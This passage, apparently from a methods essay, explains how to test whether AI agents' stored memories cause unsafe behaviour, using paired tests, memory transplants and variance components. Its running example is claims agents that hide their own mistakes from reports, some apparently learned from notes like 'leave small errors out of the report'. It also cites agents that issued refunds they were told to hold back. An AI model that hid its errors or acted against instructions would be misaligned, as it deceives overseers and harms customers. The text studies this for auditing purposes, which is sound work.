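So the insurer can't assume steady change from April to July, and it can't substitute factual questions for probes about honesty. It should also save a copy before and after any large change, such as new memory software. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) says that the damage from such an event appears in what the agent learned before it, so some probes at each checkpoint should depend on old notes.

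### Counting in both directions

The definition of a memory-induced violation counts the cases where memory does harm and ignores those where it prevents harm. Imagine a test of 200 probes with these results:

| | Safe without memory | Unsafe without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with memory | 138 | 12 |
| Unsafe with memory | 30 | 20 |

On 30 of the 200 probes, the agent is unsafe only with its memory. If all 30 match something in the memory, the induced rate is 15%. But on 12 other probes it is unsafe only without its memory, perhaps because the memory includes an auditor's advice to declare errors. In total, the agent is unsafe on 50 probes (25%) with memory and 32 (16%) without, a net increase of 9 percentage points.

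This matters when comparing teams. Suppose the results above came from a claims agent, and an audit agent was unsafe on 30 probes only when it had memory and on 40 only when it didn't. Both agents would have an induced rate of 15%, even though memory raises the claims agent's unsafe rate by 9 points and lowers the audit agent's by 5.

A one-sided count can also show an effect where none exists. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being unsafe on any probe, with or without its memory. The chance that it is unsafe with memory and safe without it is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. Requiring a match in memory would remove some of these false cases, but the net difference between the unsafe rates with and without memory would average zero even without that requirement.

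To judge whether the 9 points could be chance, testers can use McNemar's test. It ignores the 158 probes on which the two conditions agree, since they give no information about a difference, and looks at the 42 discordant ones. If memory made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and we would expect about 21 on each side. With b = 30 and c = 12, the statistic is

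(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7

When memory has no effect, a value this large turns up about once in 200 tests. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) applies a continuity correction, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it and would give 6.9 here. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly and would give about one in 125 here. Chance is a poor explanation under all three versions, but the size of the effect is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the net increase of roughly 3 to 15 points.

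A close result may be impossible to settle. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two models that disagreed on 241 questions, with one ahead by a single question. Telling them apart would take about 2.4 million questions.

The repeated runs in step five show how many of the 42 disagreements are ordinary variation. If the copy with memory gives different answers to 24 probes when testers run the set twice, memory probably doesn't explain most of the 42. With several runs in each condition, testers can calculate each probe's rate of unsafe answers in each condition, take the difference, and average over the probes. But ten runs of one probe don't count as ten probes. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) ran each case twice and grouped its results by task when calculating uncertainty. Answers from the same agent also cluster, which matters when testers pool results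 from several agents.

The choice of probes can make the comparison one-sided again. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) kept a fact for its test only if the model, with an empty memory, acted on it in fewer than 20% of attempts. That is a sensible way to test whether an agent has learned something. But if the insurer kept only the probes on which a no-memory agent behaves well, memory could hardly improve the results, and most of the 12 cases above would disappear.

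### Probes that don't reach the memory

A test may find no effect because the probes never led the agent to retrieve the relevant notes. In *What Should an Agent Remember?*, Huang (2026) stored ten short facts in a simulated memory and asked about one of them, using a search that returned three facts. The results always included the right fact when the question named the item it was about. When Huang replaced the item's name with the word "value", they included it 31% of the time, about as often as three facts picked at random would. Huang had not noticed that an earlier version of the evaluation used only questions that didn't name the item.

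The search might also miss a claims agent's April note about leaving out errors if the probe says "write up this file" without mentioning closing a case. The warning sign is that the retrieval log contains nothing relevant and the results are the same with and without memory.

Testers should then search the saved store themselves. In one of Huang's tests, the memory had room for only five facts, and in all 319 failures it had already discarded the relevant fact, so no rewording could have helped. If the insurer finds that the agent deleted its April note, the lack of an effect may be real, but if the note is still there, the probe missed it.

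The remedy is to take the probes' wording from real tasks and to add a few probes that should certainly retrieve a particular note, to check that the search works. Rewording every probe until it retrieves a damning note would be a mistake, because the agent might never retrieve that note in its real work.

The retrieval log is also worth keeping because the retrieved passages can help predict violations. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks the probe and the retrieved passages before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the memory-induced violations in the medical stream and 98% in the registrar stream, but it also raised many false alarms.

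### Agents that have met the test before

If someone has already tested the working agents, the agents' memories may contain the probes. An agent might then behave better the second time, or its notes might mention people who exist only in the test. Giving each probe a unique invented name makes such notes easy to find. Testers who find one should go back to a copy from before the first test or, if none exists, write new probes. Deleting the note may not be enough, since the agent could have drawn other lessons from the same session.

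Earlier tests can also leave traces outside the agent. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a simulated user gave the agent a fact and told it not to act on it yet. Some agents processed refunds anyway. The later probe tested whether the agent would issue the refund, but the database already recorded it, so the agent got credit without doing anything. The researchers then changed the scoring so that an episode succeeded only if the agent completed the task during that episode. In the insurer's test, the agent might delete an error from a file in one run and have nothing to report in the next. Testers therefore need to restore the files as well as the agent, and to check that the error is in place at the start of each probe.

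A frozen agent's probe results can still change if it searches the live web, because the web changes. A LessWrong post, *emergent stigmergic coordination in ai agents*, discusses Anthropic's finding that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages. Agents searching for the answer to a test question can therefore leave guesses in their queries that later agents read. Evaluators can detect this by logging the pages each agent visits, and prevent it by giving agents saved copies of web pages instead of live access.

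An agent that gave a contaminated answer might have reached the same answer without the leak. In a correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports 11 unintended solutions in one test. After it removed the leaks and reran those problems, 8 of the answers were still correct. Rerunning the probe without the leak is therefore better than discarding the result or marking it wrong.

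### An empty memory is unusual too

None of the insurer's agents has had an empty memory since 1 April. Emptying an agent's memory removes three months of experience, but it also shortens the context and may leave the instructions pointing to an empty folder. The agent might waste steps looking for its notes, or behave cautiously because it seems to be new. If so, part of the difference between running with and without memory comes from the unusual situation rather than the lost experience.

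Odd behaviour in the baseline runs, such as repeated searches of an empty folder, is one sign of this. A better check is to add a third condition with harmless memory. In the *MemTrapBench* scenario mentioned earlier, models averaged 92% with no memory, 94% with harmless memory and 31% with misleading memory, so having a memory did no harm by itself. In its other scenario, the scores were 87%, 84% and 69%. Harmless memory lowered the score by about two points there, so that part of the drop can't be blamed on the misleading content.

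The harmless memory should be about as long as the real one, but equal length doesn't make two memories equivalent. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, an excerpt from the end of the stored record was more useful to the agent than an equally long excerpt from the beginning. The researchers chose these comparisons before running the test, so they couldn't pick whichever control gave the most striking result. The insurer should also choose its comparisons in advance, and should keep the empty-memory condition as well because it is closest to the model as its developer released it.

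Even with a good baseline, switching memory on and off shows only whether memory changes an agent's behavior, not which part of the memory the agent is using. *ReplayLens* (2026) gives the example of a history in which strategy A scored 0.9 and strategy B scored 0.1. An agent that now chooses A may be comparing the scores, favoring the name A, or taking whichever record comes first. The paper reports five pairs of memory systems in which the two systems led to matching choices with the original history and with memory off, but to different choices after the researchers rearranged the records.

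The insurer can try this on a frozen claims copy by changing the April note to say that leaving out an error delayed the case. If the copy still hides 30% of its mistakes, the note's content about errors is probably not the reason.

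## Exchanging memories between agents

A *memory transplant* gives one agent's stored memory to another agent and leaves the rest of the recipient unchanged. This tests the whole store at once, whereas editing one note tests only one suspicion. If the claims agents' habit of hiding mistakes is stored in their notes, an audit agent that receives those notes should start hiding more mistakes, even though its own team rewards finding them.

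### Two roles and two memories

The full design tests each role with its own team's memory and with the other team's. *Role* here means the team's present conditions, which for the insurer's probes come down to the reward rule attached to each one. Suppose the insurer runs frozen copies of its agents in all four combinations and finds that they hide mistakes at these rates:

| | Claims memory | Audit memory |
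|---|---|---|
| Claims role | 30% | 14% |
| Audit role | 24% | 10% |

The insurer already had the 30% and the 10%. The 24% is the missing rate, h(claims, audit), so the split of the 20-point gap can now be completed:

30 − 10 = (30 − 24) + (24 − 10) = 6 + 14

By this reckoning the present role accounts for 6 points and memory for 14. But the calculation could just as well go through the other new cell, the claims role with audit memory:

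30 − 10 = (14 − 10) + (30 − 14) = 4 + 16

Now the role accounts for 4 points and memory for 16. Neither route is more correct, so the usual practice is to average their results, which gives 5 points for the present role and 15 for memory.

The two routes give different results because the claims rule adds 6 points for agents with claims notes and only 4 for agents with audit notes. This 2-point difference is the interaction, and it's too small to take seriously because its standard error would be about 3 points even with 600 independent probes in each cell. A large interaction would be a reason not to rely on the averages. For example, if the rate were 30% for claims agents with their own notes and 10% in the other three cells, the role and the memory would each have an average effect of 10 points, even though neither has any effect without the other.

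Based on the figures in the table, switching the claims agents to the audit rule would lower their rate from 30% to 24%. Giving them the audit team's notes instead would lower it to 14%. An insurer that attributed the whole gap to the current rule would have expected the rule change to lower the rate to 10%.

The table doesn't show whether the claims notes raise the rate or the audit notes lower it. Testing agents with no memory under each rule would help separate the two effects. In the earlier model-update example, agents with an empty memory hid 15% of their mistakes under the claims rule. If that is also the rate here, the claims notes raise it by 15 points and the audit notes lower it by one, so somebody should read the claims notes first.

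Testers can fill the 24% cell either by giving a claims copy probes with the audit rule attached or by loading a claims memory into an audit copy. If the agents differ only in memory and reward rule, the two results should agree, apart from chance variation. If the first method gives 24% and the second 13%, something in the claims agent that was not transferred with its memory also affects the result, perhaps a saved skill or a permission to close cases without approval.

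Moving memory between agents on the same team offers a similar check. In the version of the claims team where one agent hides 80% of its mistakes and the others hide 20%, loading that agent's memory into a colleague's copy should raise the colleague's rate to about 80% if memory causes the difference. If it doesn't, the cause is probably outside the memory store.

The transfer procedure itself can change an agent's behavior. Notes may refer to the donor by name or to files that the recipient can't open, and loading them may rebuild the search index with different settings. Testers can control for this with a sham transplant, in which they export an agent's own memory and load it back the same way. Any change in behavior after that comes from the procedure or from chance.

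### Fifty agents and an authoritarian

Alisch and colleagues carried out transplants in both directions. Their fifty agents all ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each had a persona (a fixed description of its character in the system prompt) and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task and chose whom to contact. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces.

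The researchers ran this world ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 700 hours in total. In every run, the early chatter narrowed to lasting pairs, on average about 81 of the 1,225 possible. Twenty-three pairs formed in at least four of the ten runs, compared with about 12 expected if each agent had kept its number of partners but had them chosen at random. (In ten runs with another model, Llama 4 Scout, no pair formed in four or more.) Still, 544 different pairs formed in at least one run, and 370 of those formed in only one. So agents with the same model, persona and starting point often ended up with different companions from run to run, and hence with different things to remember. Some of the variation between the insurer's agents' notes is probably due to this kind of chance.

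The researchers ran the transplants in a separate world, to which they had added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They used twenty of the ordinary agents. Each kept its persona and received the authoritarian agent's memory. In the other direction, the authoritarian agent kept its persona and received an ordinary agent's memory, which is equivalent to giving the ordinary agent the authoritarian persona.

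Frozen copies from ten checkpoints then completed 40 tasks, yielding 105 measurements of personality and behaviour. The researchers expressed the results as distances from the centre of the ordinary population, scaled so that 1 was the farthest the unmodified authoritarian agent reached.

| | Ordinary memory | Authoritarian memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

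An ordinary agent starts at 0.187, and the full distance to the authoritarian agent is 0.898 − 0.187 = 0.711. The two transplants cover these shares of it:

memory: (0.604 − 0.187) / 0.711 ≈ 0.59

persona: (0.567 − 0.187) / 0.711 ≈ 0.53

Alisch and colleagues say that transplanting either memory or persona moves the recipient "about 60% of the way" toward its donor. That figure is accurate for memory but slightly overstates the effect of persona. The memory transplant moved the recipient farther in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the average difference was only 0.037 (p = 0.02).

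If we average the effects as in the insurer's table, memory accounts for 53% of the distance and persona for 47%. This is only a rough guide, because distances don't add up the way rates do. Something that moves three metres north and then four metres east ends up five metres away, not seven. Geometry alone could explain why the shares of 59% and 53% add up to more than 100%.

The distances also varied more across memories than across personas. Twenty different personas combined with the authoritarian memory produced distances with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.075 for twenty different memories combined with the authoritarian persona. The researchers take this as a sign that an agent's memory matters more than its persona.

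However, all twenty pairs share one donor, one world and one model, so the results show a good deal about how recipients vary but almost nothing about how donors vary. The donor was also about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population, and the researchers think it plausible that with other donors persona would dominate memory, or the reverse. The tests measured personality, not misconduct, and a persona differs from a reward rule. The insurer therefore can't apply the 59% to its own case, but it has good reason to run the test itself, since notes alone moved these agents about as far as a drastic change of character did.

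### Transplants in a running world

The tests on frozen copies moved only the memory store. Alisch and colleagues also exchanged two agents' entire pasts, both memory and conversation history, and then restarted the world from its final state. These live results can't show how much the stored notes contributed, because a model can also continue earlier behaviour from a long conversation.

By the end of the original run, the authoritarian agent had stopped acting. An ordinary agent that received its past but kept its own persona took no actions in the next 24 hours, compared with 49 when it kept its own past. The authoritarian agent took 4 actions with the ordinary agent's past and none with its own. The agents wrote down their reasoning before each decision, and all 88 of these passages from the two altered agents were closer to the donor's writing than to the recipient's own. The writing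 is stronger evidence than the activity, because an agent could stop acting for other reasons and the authoritarian agent's 4 actions were far fewer than the ordinary agent's 49.

A second exchange involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who each had a regular partner. Without the exchange, Jacquelynn's account sent 53 messages in a day, all to its regular partner. With Leonard's memories, it sent 1,148, of which 37% went to Leonard's former partners and 10% to Jacquelynn's.

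Leonard's regular partner, Mary, had received no transplant, but her behavior also changed. In the undisturbed run, she sent Leonard's account 574 messages. After the exchange, she sent it none and sent 30 to the account that now had Leonard's past. In a running world, other agents respond to the altered one, and their responses become part of its input. An insurer that wants to isolate the effect of memory should use frozen copies. If it wants to know what will happen when it moves a claims agent to the audit desk, a live trial is closer to the real situation, because the audit team will also react to the agent.

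The persona still affected behavior in the live tests. On average, exchanging memories moved an agent's choice between private messages and public posts 93% of the way to the donor's, while exchanging personas moved it only 13%. For the number of actions per hour, each exchange moved the agent 54% of the way. These averages cover six accounts from two pairs of agents, too few to establish which kinds of conduct generally follow memory.

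### Histories from another model

An agent's history can also pass from one model to another. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose operator changes the model partway through a long job, for example to save money. In one of their tests, an agent buys six products over six sessions. The products must be compatible and fit a shared budget, so later sessions depend on earlier ones. After the change, the new model reads the old model's record and continues the job.

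The researchers measured habits such as the number of words in a search query. Where X is the model that produced the history and Y the one that inherits it, they define the normalised shift as

π = (v_X→Y − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

Here v_X and v_Y are the two models' averages when each works from its own history, and v_X→Y is Y's average when it works from X's history. A shift of 0 means no change, 1 means the recipient matches the source, and a negative number means the recipient moved away from the source. I used the same calculation on the distances above. In the insurer's table, it gives (24 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.70 for audit agents that receive claims memory, and 0.80 for claims agents that receive audit memory.

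In the shopping test, the small model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 3.8 words per query and the larger Qwen3.5-27B averaged 8.2. The table shows how query length changed after one model inherited the other's history.

| What the recipient read | Small model with the large one's history | Large model with the small one's history |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| History without the reasoning | 0.44 | 0.70 |
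| Summaries | −0.17 | 0.46 |

With the full history, the small model wrote about 7.9 words per query and the large one about 4.5, so each had nearly reached the other's original query length. Nobody had told either model to write longer or shorter queries.

The stronger model's history seems to help not only because it contains more successes. When Choi and colleagues kept only the pairs of runs in which both histories had the same successes and failures, session by session, the effects shrank, but inheriting from a stronger model still generally improved later performance and inheriting from a weaker one generally harmed it. Two claims agents with the same results could likewise pass on different habits.

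Passing on summaries instead of full histories reduced the transfer of habits, but the effect on scores depended on which model took over. When the large model took over from the small one, its average score across three kinds of task was 23.7% with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. When the small model took over from the large one, its average was 28.6% with the full history and 14.7% with summaries, because the summaries had removed good habits, useful information, or both.

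The comparison is flawed because the baseline for each model is its work from its own full history. The shift with summaries therefore combines the effect of using another model's history with the effect of summarizing it. Summarizing clearly mattered in the web search test, where both models made more searches with summaries than either normally did. The shifts for that habit were −3.93 and 4.04, which can't mean that a model picked up four times the other's habit. Giving each model a summary of its own history would have separated the two effects.

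The measure also becomes unstable when the source and recipient are nearly alike, because its denominator approaches zero. The researchers left such cases out. All their results come from single runs.

For the insurer, the effect of a transplant depends heavily on what its agents store. If they keep whole transcripts, a transplant moves examples of how the donor worked as well as its conclusions. Short notes may move less of the donor's manner, but they can still do harm, as the experiments by Zhao and colleagues showed. A summary would not normally mention how long the donor's search queries were, but it can include a lesson such as "leave small errors out of the report" in a single line.

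### Memories from strangers

When an audit agent starts hiding mistakes after receiving claims notes, those notes may be the cause, or any unfamiliar notes might have had the same effect. A random swap helps to distinguish these possibilities. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a list of remembered facts about a user, followed by a question about another part of the user's life. They counted a failure if the irrelevant facts had distorted at least one of three answers. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, so the same memories can affect some models much more than others.

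The researchers then shuffled the memories at random among the test cases, and failure rates fell by a factor of between 2 and 12. Most failures therefore needed a particular combination of memory and question. But the size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. They had searched for combinations that make models fail, so any reshuffling was bound to break up some of them.

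The insurer could also give the audit agents notes from a third department, such as marketing. If the agents hide 24% of their mistakes with claims notes and 11% with marketing notes, the content of the claims notes is the likely cause. If they hide 24% with both, the disruption of receiving another department's notes is a better explanation.

Testers can also move an agent to a new environment and let it keep its memory. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents simulation software that treats an agent's model, configuration, memory and tools as separate parts and connects them to ten tasks through one interface. An agent can finish in one environment and enter another with its memory intact, and Kuroki and colleagues report that its behavior in the new environment depended on its history. This is the insurer's first way of filling the 24% cell, in which a claims agent keeps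 its notes and encounters the audit rule. They also found that when agents were placed in several environments at once, one environment affected their behavior in another, which is a warning for any company that has one agent serving two teams.

### Restoring the instructions but keeping the memory

In *Layered Mutability*, the paper with the five layers, Tallam tested whether restoring an agent's original self-description would reset the agent. A company may make a similar assumption when it moves an agent to a new team and gives it new instructions. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and its original self-description told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for short, decisive answers. Under the new description, users repeatedly told the agent that they valued speed, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to save. Tallam then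 restored the original description and left the memory in place.

The agent then advised on five workplace problems, such as an odd-looking payment too small to trigger a manual check. Another model rated how strongly each answer showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No memory | Memory from the decisive period |
|---|---|---|
| Careful description | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Decisive description | 7.0 | 7.0 |

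The edit had raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of them remained after Tallam undid it:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

So 68% of the shift remained. By the same calculation, about 94% remained on the ratings for thoroughness and for awareness of uncertainty. The restored agent scored only 3.6 for how well its answers fitted its own self-description, while the other three versions scored 7.0.

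It is less clear that the memory preserved the agent's character under the edited description. The users made direct requests, including one to remember that speed mattered more than completeness for this team. An agent that had kept the careful description throughout might have saved the same requests and also scored 5.4. Tallam didn't test such an agent, so the experiment can't show whether the score reflects a lasting effect of the edited description or obedience to the users' requests.

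The decisive description had also reached the top of the scale by itself, so adding the memory could not raise the score in the bottom row. The experiment used five problems, one family of models and a model as judge, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But it shows that rewriting an agent's instructions may not be enough to reset it, which is a good reason to test a claims agent with its old notes before trusting it at the audit desk.

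### Notes written on the job

The main objection to splitting a gap between role and memory is that the two are not independent. An agent writes its memory while doing a job, and the job affects what it notices and records. Alisch and colleagues describe their own agents' personas as "coupled" with their memories. They suggest that an agent with an anxious persona would probably be more likely to remember being ignored than one that cares only about its tasks. The insurer's claims notes may likewise reflect the claims rule. If so, it seems odd to attribute 15 points to memory and 5 to the role, since the role also affected what went into the memory.

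A transplant partly answers this objection. In the insurer's ordinary work, claims notes always come with the claims rule, so observation alone can't separate their effects. The transplant creates the two missing combinations, claims notes without the claims rule and the claims rule without claims notes. However, it measures only the effect of having those notes now, wherever they came from.

An agent's memory can also describe its present role. If a claims agent's note says that the team rewards closing claims quickly, an audit agent that receives the note has two reward rules in its context, the claims team's and its own. Testers can identify such lines in advance and run the transplant with and without them to measure how much they affect the result.

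Assigning the memories at random makes the comparison more reliable. The insurer can use each of its twelve memory stores equally often under each reward rule, and randomly assign the stores to test copies. Testers then can't pick the most damning claims folder as the donor. Because both roles are tested with the same set of memories, a difference between the roles can't come from a difference in the notes, even one that nobody thought to record.

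Exchanging memories still leaves testers with only twelve histories. A thousand probes per store would show precisely how agents behave with these notes, but would reveal little about what a thirteenth agent would have written. If one of the six claims agents had a very unusual spring, its notes make up a sixth of the evidence about claims memory, no matter how often testers use them.

Random assignment also doesn't show *which part* of a history matters. The claims stores differ from the audit stores in cases, customers, supervisors and reward rule, and handing over a whole store transfers all of these together. To separate their effects, the insurer would have to assign experiences rather than stores. It could start fresh copies from the April state and randomly assign each one claims or audit cases and, independently, a reward rule. After a simulated three months, all the copies would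 take the same probes. If the copies rewarded for speed hid more mistakes whichever cases they had handled, the old reward rule would be the likely cause. This takes much more work than moving folders. The simulated customers would also need to respond to what each agent does, because a recording of real customers can't react to a different answer.

Some combinations will also remain artificial. An audit agent whose notes describe three months of closing claims may notice that they don't fit its job, and then ignore them or become unusually cautious. Its 24% would be the rate of an agent that no team uses. This matters less if the insurer often moves agents between desks and lets them keep their notes, because it then needs to test such combinations.

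A frozen copy shows only how an agent behaves when it first encounters the other team's rule. At work, an audit agent with claims notes would soon start adding audit notes, and the old habit could fade or strengthen. Even the live transplants lasted only a day, which is too short to show which happens. To find out, the insurer could let some of the altered copies continue with simulated work and give frozen versions of them the same probes every few weeks.

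## Separating team, history and chance in the numbers

The 20-point gap between the insurer's teams is an estimate, and its reliability depends on how many separate pieces of evidence support it. Suppose each of the twelve agents answers the same 100 probes once, which gives 1,200 responses. If a claims agent hides a mistake on one probe, the reason may be something all claims agents share, something in that agent's own notes, an unusually tempting probe, or chance.

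A *mixed model* is a regression that estimates how much each of these contributes. It treats the difference between the teams as a fixed quantity to measure, and the agents and probes as samples from larger populations. For agent a on team t, answering probe p,

y = μ + Tₜ + Aₐ + Pₚ + (TP)ₜₚ + (AP)ₐₚ + e

Here y is 1 if the agent hides its mistake and 0 if it doesn't, μ is the overall rate, and T is the difference between the team's rate and μ. Each of the other terms averages zero and has its own variance, called a *variance component*.

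| Term | What a large variance means | What reduces its effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agent within team, A | Agents on one team have different rates because of their separate histories | More agents |
| Probe, P | Some probes tempt every agent more than others do | Giving both teams the same probes |
| Team by probe, TP | Some probes tempt one team in particular | More probes |
| Agent by probe, AP | An agent's notes affect it on some probes and not others | More agents or more probes |
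| Repeated sampling, e | One frozen copy answers the same probe differently on different runs | More agents, probes or runs |

A tempting probe raises both teams' rates, so the probe term cancels. For this reason, *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, gives each question its own random term when comparing three agent systems on the same questions.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the last term. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each task and found that results still varied at that setting. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One answer per agent and probe isn't enough to separate this variation from the agent-by-probe term, so the analysis needs the repeated runs on frozen copies.

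This way of dividing up error comes from *generalisability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) explains that older test theory split a score's variance into a true score and a single error term. Generalisability theory splits the error by source, and what counts as error depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw.

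That choice can greatly change how reliable a ranking is. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to 22 agent benchmarks. It defined reliability as the share of variance, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with one particular scaffold (the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions), had reliabilities between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves had reliabilities between 0.148 and 0.841, partly because a model's advantage can depend on its scaffold. Likewise, the insurer's results may measure the twelve agents very well but be poor evidence about the model or the teams.

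### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of variance that lies between agents. After taking out the difference between the teams, it is

ρ = σ²_A / (σ²_A + σ²_W)

where σ²_A is the variance between agents on the same team and σ²_W is the variance within one agent's answers. If ρ is 0, an agent's first answer gives no clue to its others beyond the team's average. If ρ is 1, each agent either always hides its mistakes or never does, so its hundredth answer adds nothing to its first.

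Even a ρ of 0.05 can mean sizeable differences between agents. For a team that hides 30% of its mistakes, the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and 5% of that is 0.0105. The square root of 0.0105 is about 0.10, so the claims agents' true rates would typically lie about 10 percentage points above or below the team's average. If the team instead had five agents at 20% and one at 80%, ρ would be about 0.24.

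With m responses from each agent, the variance of a team's average is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor called the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95

Dividing 1,200 by 5.95 leaves the information of about 200 independent responses. If all 1,200 were independent, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 600 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 600) ≈ 2.2 points

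Multiplying the standard error by √5.95 raises it to about 5.5 points. The 95% confidence interval, which also allows for the small number of agents, widens from 16–24 points to about 8–32. The gap is still clearly above zero, but the insurer can no longer tell whether it is modest or large.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a *clustered standard error*, which makes this correction directly from the data:

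SE²_clustered = SE²_ordinary + (1/n²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄)

Here sᵢ,c is the score on response i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. When responses in the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations from it are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller's clusters are groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. In tests of Anthropic models on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

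For the insurer, each cluster is an agent and s̄ is the average for that agent's team. *evalci* (2026), a ready-made library for comparing evaluations, instead treats repeated answers to one test item as a cluster. If the insurer clustered only by probe, the standard error would leave out the variation that comes from the agents' histories.

Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends a correction when a trial that assigns whole hospitals or schools to treatments has fewer than about 40 clusters. With twelve agents, it may be simplest to calculate each agent's rate and compare the six claims rates with the six audit rates.

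Hemming and Taljaard also warn that the design effect needs an intraclass correlation on the scale of proportions, whereas mixed models for yes-or-no answers usually work in log odds. On the log-odds scale, the variance within an agent is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.3, so a variance of 0.24 between agents gives a correlation of about 0.07. Converted to proportions, the same variance gives a correlation of about 0.05 for a team that hides 30% of its mistakes and 0.02 for one that hides 10%.

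Research on AI agents often uses the term "intraclass correlation" differently. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting it alongside accuracy, but their clusters are questions, so a high value means that questions differ reliably in difficulty and that the agent is consistent on each one. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, values ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest, and the researchers call 0.75 or more good. In the insurer's test, where the clusters are agents, a value of 0.75 would make 1,200 responses equivalent to 16 independent ones.

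Mustahsan and colleagues give one formula for a confidence interval that divides by the total number of trials, as if they were all independent. The insurer would get 2.2 points using that formula. A later formula in the paper correctly separates variance between questions from variance within them.

The correlation itself is hard to estimate. Six agents with identical true rates of 30% would still differ in their observed rates by about 4.6 points (one standard deviation) over 100 probes, so the analysis must subtract that much variation before attributing any to history. Twelve agents are also too few to show precisely how much agents vary in general. If the estimated correlation were 0.05, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.02 to 0.15, which puts the design effect anywhere between 3 and 16. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reported a similarly imprecise estimate from five models,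 four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, with a reliability coefficient of 0.251 and an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

### More probes or more agents

The right standard error is 2.2 points if the insurer only wants to know whether these six claims agents, with their present notes, hide more mistakes than these six audit agents, because differences between the agents are then part of what it is measuring. But if it wants to know how working in the claims department affects an agent, its six claims agents are a sample of the histories the department could have produced, and the standard error is 5.5 points.

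Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, make this distinction for tasks. Repeated attempts can measure an agent's success on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as anyone likes, but they leave uncertainty about tasks outside the set. Their formula works for histories too. With k agents on a team and m responses from each, the variance of the team's average is

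(σ²_A + σ²_W / m) / k

More probes shrink only the second term. Adding the variances for the two teams gives these standard errors for the gap, with ρ at 0.05:

| Agents per team | Probes per agent | Total responses | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 240 | 7.0 points |
| 6 | 100 | 1,200 | 5.5 points |
| 6 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 5.0 points |
| 12 | 50 | 1,200 | 4.2 points |
| 24 | 25 | 1,200 | 3.3 points |

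Using ten times as many probes reduces the error by half a point, while spreading the original 1,200 responses over four times as many agents reduces it by more than two points. Hemming and Taljaard similarly advise adding clusters to medical trials before enlarging the existing ones. Hardy and colleagues prove a similar limit for benchmarks, where having few scaffolds has the same effect as the insurer having few histories. They estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

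(The table assumes that no probe tempts one team in particular. If some do, the insurer also needs a reasonable variety of probes, and 25 may be too few.)

### When a team shares one memory

These calculations assume that each agent has its own history. If each team's agents instead read and write a single shared store, the six claims agents have one memory among them, so their rates will probably be close together, and so will the audit agents'. The intraclass correlation within teams then comes out near zero, the design effect near 1, and the standard error near 2.2 points. With only two histories, the analysis has the least information but appears most precise.

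Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, criticise a medical trial with this structure. Researchers in Thailand tested a therapy for older adults with symptoms of depression by comparing 41 participants at a hospital that offered it with 41 at a hospital that didn't. The degrees of freedom for testing the therapy equal the number of hospitals minus the number of conditions, which is zero. If one group did better, nobody could tell whether the therapy or the hospital was responsible, and recruiting more participants at each hospital would not have helped. The critics recommend calling such a study a quasi-experiment and treating its results as associations.

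The insurer with two shared stores is in the same position. If claims histories vary by about 10 points and audit histories by about 7, as in the example above, the gap between one history of each kind has a standard error of at least

√(0.0105 + 0.0045) ≈ 12 points

however many probes the agents answer. The insurer couldn't even discover those 10 and 7 points from its own data, since each team has only one history and so nothing to compare it with.

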